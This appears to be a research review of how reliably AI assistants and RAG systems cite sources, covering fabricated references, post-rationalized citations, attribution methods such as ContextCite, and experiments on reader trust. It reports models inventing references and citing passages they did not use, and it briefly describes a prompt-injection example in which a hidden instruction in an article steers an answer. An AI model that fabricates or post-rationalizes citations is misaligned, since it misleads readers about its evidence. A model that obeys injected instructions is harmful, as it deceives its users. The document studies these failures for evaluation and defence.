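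A cited source is less likely to fully support a longer unit of text. Suppose each atomic claim has an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A sentence with three such claims then has about a 70% chance (0.89³) of being fully supported. An audit of such sentences would count about 30% of them as not fully supported, but only 11% of their atomic claims as unsupported. Claims in a real sentence are seldom independent, so the gap would usually be smaller.

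Citation accuracy also varies between products on the same test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews results for deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. On DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

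More searching may not make a model's sources support its claims any better. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether the pages supported the claims. The models did worst on the last. When they searched more deeply, their links still worked and were still relevant, but the pages supported fewer of the claims. A reader who only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject would miss this decline.

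### Sources that do not exist

Audits of whether citations support claims usually start with pages that researchers can open, so they can leave out invented links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated, and argues that leaving these out makes measures of support overestimate reliability. If 10% of an assistant's links are invented and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all its links do.

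Invented web addresses are now rare in some products, including the four assistants that Amani and colleagues studied. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, by contrast, 154 of the citations in Grok 3's responses to 200 prompts led to error pages. Invented references can also be concentrated in one category. Almost all the citations in *OpenBioRQ* pointed to real records, but GLM-5.1 was an exception, and most of the references it invented were registration numbers for clinical trials.

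The problem is far worse when a model has to supply references from its parameters. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that 14% to 95% were invented, depending on the model. A language model can easily combine real author names, familiar conferences and plausible titles into a reference that looks like any other.

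Software can check that a cited source exists more easily than it can check that the source supports the claim. The *GHOSTCITE* program extracts the title from a reference and looks for it in academic databases, then on the open web. It accepts the reference if the cited title is more than 90% similar to the closest title it found, based on how many characters would have to change to make them match. Because it compares only titles, a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass.

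The program also raises false alarms. It flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid. These appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of those examined. The rate was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Authors made citation errors long before language models existed, so the increase is better evidence of AI's influence than the overall rate.

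### Sources that exist but are poor

A cited page can support a claim and still be unreliable. The two audits' findings seem to conflict on how often this happens in AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery gave the cited websites a mean credibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the results on Google's first page. Agnoli and colleagues found that the medical overviews cited slightly worse pages than ordinary search returned, relying more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on academic health systems and government services.

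Agnoli and colleagues point out that they scored individual pages, for example on whether the authors had credentials and disclosed conflicts of interest, while the earlier audit scored whole websites. The choice of comparison may matter as much, because Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the top five search results, whereas the full first page contains many links to social media. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also used only the top five results, the overviews' advantage disappeared, and the top result alone was more credible than the sources in the overview. Someone who used to read only the first few results would therefore not get more credible sources from an overview.

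The overviews also drew on pages that such a reader would not have seen. In the audit of trending queries, 29.8% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results. Their average credibility was slightly higher than that of the cited websites that did.

A source may also have an interest in what it recommends. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. The review does recommend the product, so it fully supports the answer, but readers may think the review is independent. They propose that an auditor record a failure only if the source has a relevant relationship, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship matters to that claim, and the answer does not disclose the relationship. They tested this rule on artificial records,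 so there is no estimate yet of how common such cases are.

### Sources written by AI

Some cited pages were themselves written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The assistants cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

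Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These are percentages of all the sources each assistant cited, including those Allaham and Diakopoulos could not read, so they are not directly comparable with the overall 16%.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. It made no errors on 200 texts people had written before 2022 or on 200 texts the researchers generated with recent models. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, assuming AI wrote all of them. If it misses a similar share elsewhere and seldom flags human writing, the true proportion is higher than 16%.

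An AI-written page may contain a claim that a language model invented. If a second model cites the page for that claim, the citation will pass any test of whether the source supports the claim. Readers would also have trouble recognizing that AI wrote the page. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked through 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged, and none disclosed that AI had helped to write them. The study did not test whether these pages were accurate, and an AI-written page may well be correct.

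## Whether the model used the source it cites

A page can support a statement even if the model did not use it to produce that statement. Comparing the page with the statement cannot show whether the model used the page, so researchers change the documents the model receives and record what happens to its answer and citations.

### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Post-rationalization, which means finding a document only after producing the statement, violates the third condition.

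In Wallat and colleagues' Berlin example, the answer and its citation look the same whether the model took "Berlin" from the document or from its parameters. When an answer comes from the parameters, they would want the model to cite itself or leave the citation out.

If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model change its statement or turn to other evidence. The citation should also stay the same when someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer doesn't change.

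### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite irrelevant text. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a better design in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one of their runs, a model received five retrieved passages and was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about Ledger that mentions the role.

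The researchers then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. That passage was the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When they asked the question again, the model still named Ledger but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and supported the answer.

The original test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. Wallat and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They planted phrases that were usually two to four tokens long. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had judged that document relevant but not cited it before, in 55% when it had already cited the document for something else, and in 12% when the document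 was chosen at random.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. That figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation under the most favourable conditions, not the share of citations in ordinary answers that are unfaithful. It also excludes the answers in which the original statement did not reappear, about a third of them.

### Subtracting what happens without planting

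A raw rate doesn't show how many citations the planted words caused, because the model might have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control with the same passages but without the planted words, and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the main version, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the statement. The control rate in this version is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input, and the model, set to always pick the most probable token, repeats its original answer.

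| Dataset | Text in the passages | Statements tested | Citations that moved | Effect of planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

RAGTruth also has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether this or the type of text explains its lower rate.

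The control, a rate measured without planted words, matters most when the researchers plant words in a passage that the model already cites for a different sentence. If they count any citation of that passage in the new answer, the rate is 79–90% with planting. Without planting it is 100%, because they selected only passages that the answer already cited. The difference is −10 to −21 percentage points, so the high rate with planting is an artefact of how they chose the passages, not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported comes from this version of the test without a control, so the planted words may account for only part of it.

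Even a well-controlled effect can be interpreted in more than one way. Khan and Bhuyan note that the planted words are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might be following its instructions by citing it. In the Ledger example, the four words follow a text about the Joker, and a model could treat them as the start of "Heath Ledger plays the Joker". The test also measures what makes the model cite a passage, which is not quite the same as where it got the answer. The model may have taken Ledger's role from passage 1 and still cited passage 4.

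Evidence from inside a model fits the idea that matching words attract citations. Van Dort and Heuss ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to find which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. In their example, the question asks for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document names Kampala. Swapping the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. That activation seems to record that the document mentions the same country. Activations at the answer itself had less influence than van Dort and Heuss expected, which suggests that citing and answering may be parallel processes. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes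 may still overlap.

### Training models to answer correctly

Developers increasingly train search agents with rewards for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also makes citations more faithful, using three agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the untrained model's citations followed the planted words in 14.0% of cases, compared with 12.8% for Search-R1, 14.1% for ReSearch and 14.7% for R-Search. No agent improved significantly on any dataset, and R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, at 5.9% compared with 2.9% for the untrained model.

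The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The result is unsurprising, since an agent loses no reward for giving the right answer with the wrong citation. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search, so training could still affect citations when an agent chooses its own sources.

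### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer comes from the passages or from the model's parameters. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had relied on the passages. If it gave the original number, it had relied on its parameters, because the passages no longer contained that number.

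Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the model's parameters rather than the passages. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not help readers tell where a claim came from.

These rates depend on the design of the test. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Models seem more likely to accept a plausible error. An early version of the test also left passage titles unchanged, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the original year after the date in its text had been changed to 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

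Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers could not identify the claims that came from the model's parameters. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model that answers from its parameters picks a citation that agrees with the answer. The argument is sound for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain their result. Their edits had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passages contradicted those claims. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the failure looks more like a weakness of the checkers.

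### What small models can show about current products

An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model can show that post-rationalization happens in a fluent model given a supporting passage, and that rewarding correct answers does not necessarily fix it. It can't establish how often post-rationalization happens in ChatGPT or Claude, which run on other models with their own training and citation formats.

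The effect of model size is also uncertain. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the share of claims that came from the model's parameters rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest. But Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, so the model family matters too. The trend may not continue beyond 14 billion parameters.

Two studies of larger models suggest that the problem persists. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) traced frontier models' better-scoring scientific answers to their parameters instead of the retrieved text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested ten proprietary models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had to name the lines behind each answer. When the documents contradicted what the models had learned in training, more of the correct answers came without the correct lines. Citing the wrong lines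 does not prove post-rationalization, though, so neither study supplies the missing rate. The planting test could, since it requires only control of the documents and access to the answers, and developers have both when they supply their own documents through an API.

### Removing passages from the context

Another way to look for the cause of a statement is to remove parts of the context (the documents in the model's input) and measure how much less probable the statement becomes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of ablation into a general method that works on statements the model has already written and needs no citation markers.

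The method splits the context into sentences and removes a random selection of them, keeping each with a probability of one half. It then computes the probability, f, that the model gives to its original statement with only the remaining sentences in view. After repeating this with at least 32 random selections, it fits a linear model:

log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was removed. The weight wᵢ is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left side converts the probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which suits a linear formula. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 selections were enough to identify the two most important of the context's 98 sentences.

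To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the model became to generate the statement. On three datasets and two small models, their method matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and averaging the model's attention weights.

The main drawback is that each statement requires at least 32 extra runs of the model. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares the model's output probabilities before and after each removal instead of fitting a linear model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) removes text only during a training stage, to learn which parts of the attention mechanism predict the effect of each removal. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new statement then takes less than half the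 time of one run, with similar accuracy.

### Two documents that state the same fact

Ablation has trouble with duplicates. Suppose documents A and B both state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and compare a model that depends on them with one that already knows the answer. The probabilities of "Berlin" might be:

| Documents kept | Model depends on the documents | Model already knows the answer |
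|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Removing either document alone changes nothing for either model. A method that removes one document at a time would therefore score both documents zero and wrongly suggest that the first model ignored them.

Methods that remove several documents at once do better. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, averaging each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. For the model that depends on the documents, whichever one is added first raises the probability by 0.85 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.425. Fitting a linear model to the four probabilities gives the same weights. Both methods correctly show that the documents mattered, but they split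 the credit equally even if the model took the answer from A and never used B. Shapley values are also practical only for a small number of documents.

Real documents often repeat facts. A summary, for example, may repeat a figure from a chart. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of the questions in a benchmark on long PDFs had an exact copy of a required fact outside the place marked as the source. They also tested four models on a separate set of facts with known copies, covering the marked place and then every copy. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when the marked place was covered but became wrong when every copy was covered. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

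In Yuan and colleagues' tests, ContextCite also split the credit among copies of a fact. The marked passage scored about a third as much when the fact had copies as when it didn't, while all the copies together received about as much as a single passage would. Yuan and colleagues conclude that covering every copy can show whether an answer depends on a fact being in the document, but it can't show which copy the model read.

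Removing every copy doesn't fully settle whether the model used the documents, because a model that can answer without them may still have drawn on them when they were available. Abbas and colleagues tested claims on Qwen2.5-7B, which could produce the correct number without any documents for 220 of them. When the documents gave a false number, the model gave that number in 191 of those 220 cases. ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying whether this model's claims came from its parameters or from the passages, although only 35 of the claims came from the parameters.

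### When a supporting source is enough

A post-rationalized citation can still help someone who only wants a true answer, if they check the document and find it reliable. A good encyclopedia's entry on Germany is evidence that Berlin is the capital, whether or not the model used it. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a passage which agrees with a claim but did not produce it is evidence "lacking confirmatory power".

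A cited document is weaker evidence for an answer if the model chose it because it matched that answer. Suppose a system retrieves five pages about the maximum dose of a drug. Four give a new, lower limit, and one outdated page gives the old limit, which the model learned in training. If the model answers from its parameters and cites the outdated page, that page fully supports the answer, but a reader who opens only that page won't learn that the other four give a lower limit. A supporting source is enough when the reader can judge whether it is current, or when reliable sources don't conflict.

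Post-rationalization can also cause errors later, when the model's parameters go out of date. The test that replaced numbers in the documents simulates this. When the models kept the old number, the cited passage no longer supported it, so a reader who checked the passage would have caught the error. But before the change, the same model could have given correct answers with supporting citations, so a company that tested only whether the citations supported the answers would have had no warning.

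When a statement is false, faithfulness also helps a reader who wants the truth. If a model misreads a passage, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while ablation can point to the passage the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores than when given the whole context.

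ContextCite was also tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to control the model's answer. In one example, an article contains a hidden instruction to say that a candidate has dropped out of an election. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in more than 95% of cases. A tool that only looks for sources that support the answer could instead cite another article that agrees with it, and the reader would not see the instruction that produced the answer.

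## What readers do with citations

A cited source protects a reader from a wrong answer only if the reader looks at it. Many readers don't, and some treat the link itself as a sign that the answer is sound. Experiments have measured how much people say they trust an answer, whether they open its sources, and how often they accept a wrong answer (overreliance). Trust and overreliance don't always rise and fall together, because links can make a wrong answer look better justified and still lead more people to reject it.

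### Trust in cited answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people in March 2024 and had each of them ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations with every answer. Software found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so ChatGPT wrote the answer without access to them. For some participants, the software replaced these valid citations with random ones from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only when they moved the mouse over it.

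Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They gave higher ratings to answers with citations, but rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none.

Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). This makes the lower rating for random citations hard to explain, because a random numeral looks the same as a valid one until someone hovers over it. Of the participants who saw citations, 42% checked at least once, so those who caught a bad one may have become wary of later answers. The groups could also have differed by chance. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so its result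 is less certain than the published statistics suggest.

Hovering over a citation is an imprecise measure of checking, because it shows only the source's address and can happen by accident. Participants reported less trust in the answers they checked, but this is a correlation. Ding and colleagues expected it because they regard checking as a sign of distrust. Participants may also have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address. Answers with random citations that participants had checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking may therefore remove any trust that random citations add.

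A larger experiment on AI search had a similar result. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral (2025) found that links raised Americans' trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before collecting the data.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either correct or incorrect. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, some had a confidence rating such as "85%", some had both icons and a sentence about confidence, and some had none of these.

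The type of indicator accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust. People trusted answers with source icons about a sixth of a standard deviation more than answers with a percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, and participants trusted correct answers almost two standard deviations more than incorrect ones.

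These results conflict less than they seem to. The experiment used screenshots, so participants could not click on the sources, and it tested only how source icons affect a first impression. Participants had no decision to make and saw no second answer for comparison. Ding's participants chose their own questions and could hover over the citations, which may have given them more reason to notice the citations. The disappearance of the effect is also less reassuring than it sounds. Someone who has just learned that an answer is wrong no longer needs clues about it, but in ordinary use nobody reveals the correct answer, and the first impression may be all the reader has.

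Some readers also think a citation shows how the system reached its answer. One of the eight people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed felt that a link made it seem the AI systems "actually went in and did research to formulate this answer." In Ding's experiment, that inference would have been wrong for every citation, including the valid ones, because the software added them after ChatGPT had finished its answer.

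### Whether sources change decisions

People can rate an answer highly and still not act on it, so *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people decided. In a preregistered experiment, 308 US adults answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI called Theta that was right half the time. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity.

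The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, so intuition tended to favour the wrong answer. Theta gave either a bare answer or an answer with an explanation, and either version could come with three links to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

The table shows the share of cases in which participants submitted the same answer as Theta. The last column is the share when Theta was right minus the share when it was wrong, so a higher number means participants were better at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.

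| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When answers came without an explanation, links cut readers' agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised their agreement with right answers by six. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which is less useful, since a persuasive paragraph can accompany either.

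Links made people somewhat more accurate, but even with links and no explanation, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, links also raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. People rated the justification for these wrong answers at 3.90 with links and 2.81 without.

The best response depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people answered 52.6% of questions correctly when they had links alone and 51.5% when they also had an explanation. If they treated an AI that was right 90% of the time the same way, they would score about 69% with links alone and 74% with both. Adding the explanation would raise scores once the AI's accuracy passed about 57%. But someone who accepted every answer from the 90% accurate AI would score 90%, so on questions as misleading as these, judging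 the answers independently could lower people's scores.

### How often people check

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on at least one link in 25.8% of the cases where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked on at least one link every time they could. The rate can be much higher when a researcher is watching. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and the click rate was 63.8%.

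Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked a link, compared with 49.2% when they had links but did not click. The gap was larger when Theta was wrong (37.0% against 24.2%) than when it was right (81.7% against 74.8%). Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because careful people clicked more often. Those who opened a source for a wrong answer still got the question wrong 63% of the time.

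Some of the benefit appeared even when people didn't click a link. When Theta was wrong, people's accuracy was 19.5% without links and about five points higher when they had links but ignored them. By this estimate, a little under half of the overall improvement on wrong answers came from cases in which nobody opened a source. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may encourage slower thinking, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the cases without links include people careful enough to click, while the cases with ignored links exclude them.

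People checked right and wrong answers about equally often. When a response had no explanation, they clicked 28.2% of the time if Theta was right and 27.9% if it was wrong. The screenshot experiment helps explain why, since its participants rated right and wrong answers almost equally accurate (3.78 and 3.63 out of 5) before learning which were correct. Few readers would know that the starting dose in the wrong medical answer, 500 mg twice a day, was five times the correct one.

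Users' reports suggest that checking is common but irregular in everyday use. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking up more information online and reviewing the sources the AI provided. When asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves and 38.9% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects.

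These answers are consistent with the low click rates. A person who opens one source a month can truthfully report checking some of the time, and people may also overestimate how often they checked. High stakes may change behaviour less than the survey suggests. When Kim and other colleagues ran an earlier experiment with medical questions, participants clicked on sources only about 7% of the time.

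### When checking is worth the effort

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that it has to make verification easy enough to be worthwhile. If verifying an answer takes as much work as finding it, the reader can either trust the AI blindly or do the whole task themselves.

Their main example is a maze. The AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can instead trace the line and check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker. Computer science has many problems like this, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

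The person can then accept the answers that pass and spend time only on the mazes where the AI has failed. Together, the two can do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person. If the AI's path is bad, another may still exist, and the person has to look for it.

Fok and Weld examined 29 published comparisons of people working with and without AI explanations. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes were public, and the comparisons covered tasks as different as trivia and sepsis treatment.

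A citation is like the drawn path when it leads to a sentence that states the answer, but it helps less when it leads to a long page. To check Theta's claim about Brazil, a participant had to open one page for Brazil's population and another for South America's, find both figures and divide, much as they would have with a search engine. Citations save the most work when a passage is hard to find but easy to recognize, such as one clause in a 200-page contract.

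How much a citation helps readers verify an answer also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. Showing a person the path to that exit proves little unless they also see the shortest paths to the other two. Many questions to search assistants require a similar comparison, such as which phone has the best battery or which treatment has the fewest side effects. A page that praises one phone's battery supports the answer, but readers can't verify that it is the best without information about the other phones.

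Kim and colleagues found that people who clicked on links spent 2.11 minutes on a question, while people who had links but didn't click spent 1.08. If clicking caused the whole 10.9-point difference in accuracy, each additional correct answer took about nine minutes of extra time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because people who click may be slower or more careful anyway. Many readers would not spend nine minutes to avoid an error about a recipe, though most would spend far longer if the question were about a drug.

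Low click rates therefore don't prove that readers are careless. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by what the person could have expected beforehand, rather than only by whether the AI turned out to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, relying on the AI is sensible even when it errs. This standard favours a reader who skips the sources when looking up a football fixture. It is harder to apply to the medical answers in the previous sections, where audits found many unsupported statements, because readers can't easily know how reliable the assistant is on a given subject.

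### Putting the evidence next to the answer

If people don't check sources because it takes too much effort, putting the evidence in the answer should lead more of them to read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, built a fact-checking display of this kind. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, the display showed an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict, which was wrong half the time, or do more research.

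Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 38 points, compared with 5 points for the best of Theta's responses.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the position of the evidence, because no group received ordinary links and much else differed from Kim's study. Participants judged an AI's verdict on a disputed claim, a task that encourages checking. They also saw how certain the AI was, and they could decline a verdict without supplying an answer of their own. Kim's participants, by contrast, answered questions that most people get wrong. The experiment does show that people will read evidence when it is one click away and the task gives them a reason to.

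The study also complicates the argument about effort. In an early version, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true, and some read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The early readers' approach was reasonable, because reading the two documents was most of the work of fact-checking a claim, and the AI's verdict added little after that. Placing documents beside an answer saves people from having to find them, but people still have to read and judge them.

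Fewer participants opened every document when the display included a written explanation that quoted from the documents (55–57%, compared with 83% of those who had no explanation). Those who saw the explanation were not significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues think that explanations built around quotations may make errors easier to notice, and one participant reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic" that way. Theta's explanations did increase agreement with wrong answers, but they were ordinary paragraphs without quotations.

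Some of Theta's explanations contained enough information for a reader to reject the answer. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This comparison is rough because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the two groups covered different questions. Checking took little effort because the figures were in the same paragraph. Most people still accepted the answer, so making checking easy is evidently not enough if readers never start to check.

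Short quotations from the source are a natural compromise between a bare link and a whole document. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed only eight people, aged 16 to 29, and showed them pictures of a chatbot. The interviewees liked the versions with excerpts because they could see "exactly which part was taken from the source." They also preferred excerpts that expanded within the answer to pop-up windows that covered it. The experiment that followed did not include excerpts, so it can't confirm that they help people catch errors.

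Readers also need to know where excerpts come from. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiar names would not sway participants, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants looked for other signs of quality. One tended to side with the AI if the evidence contained "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the display didn't show whether any source was respectable. Readers may therefore trust a quoted statistic even when it comes from an unreliable page.

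The system also selects which words to quote. If it quoted the outdated page in the earlier drug-dose example, the reader could confirm in seconds that the page gives the old, higher limit, and would still take too much of the drug. A link to the full page might at least lead the reader to the date at the top.

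## Showing the training data behind an output

The citations described so far link to documents that a system found for a particular question. But much of what a language model writes comes from its parameters, which it learned earlier from training data. The training documents aren't in the model's input when it answers, so it can't reread them or reliably point to them. Their effect is also harder to test, because removing a training document means retraining the model, while removing a retrieved document takes only one more run.

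### Matching an answer to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for phrases from its answer. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlighted those words and listed training documents that contain the exact phrase.

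The first of the tool's five steps finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the tool drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match. Scanning trillions of tokens for every stretch would take too long, so the developers built an index that sorts all positions in the training data by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words. If a phrase isn't in the index, one of the two entries on either side of where it would be shares the longest beginning with it, so one search from each token of the answer is enough to find the longest match that starts there.

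Many of these matches are ordinary phrases, so the second step keeps the rare ones. The tool looks up how common each token is in the training data and multiplies the frequencies within each match. A match of three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the data scores one in a billion. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring matches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues first tried keeping the longest matches, but these led to less relevant documents.

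In the third step, the tool fetches up to ten passages for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more. The fourth step merges overlapping stretches into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. The fifth step ranks the documents by a keyword score that compares each one with the user's question and the model's answer. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents and the phrases found in them.

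The training data for the largest OLMo model the tool supports contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

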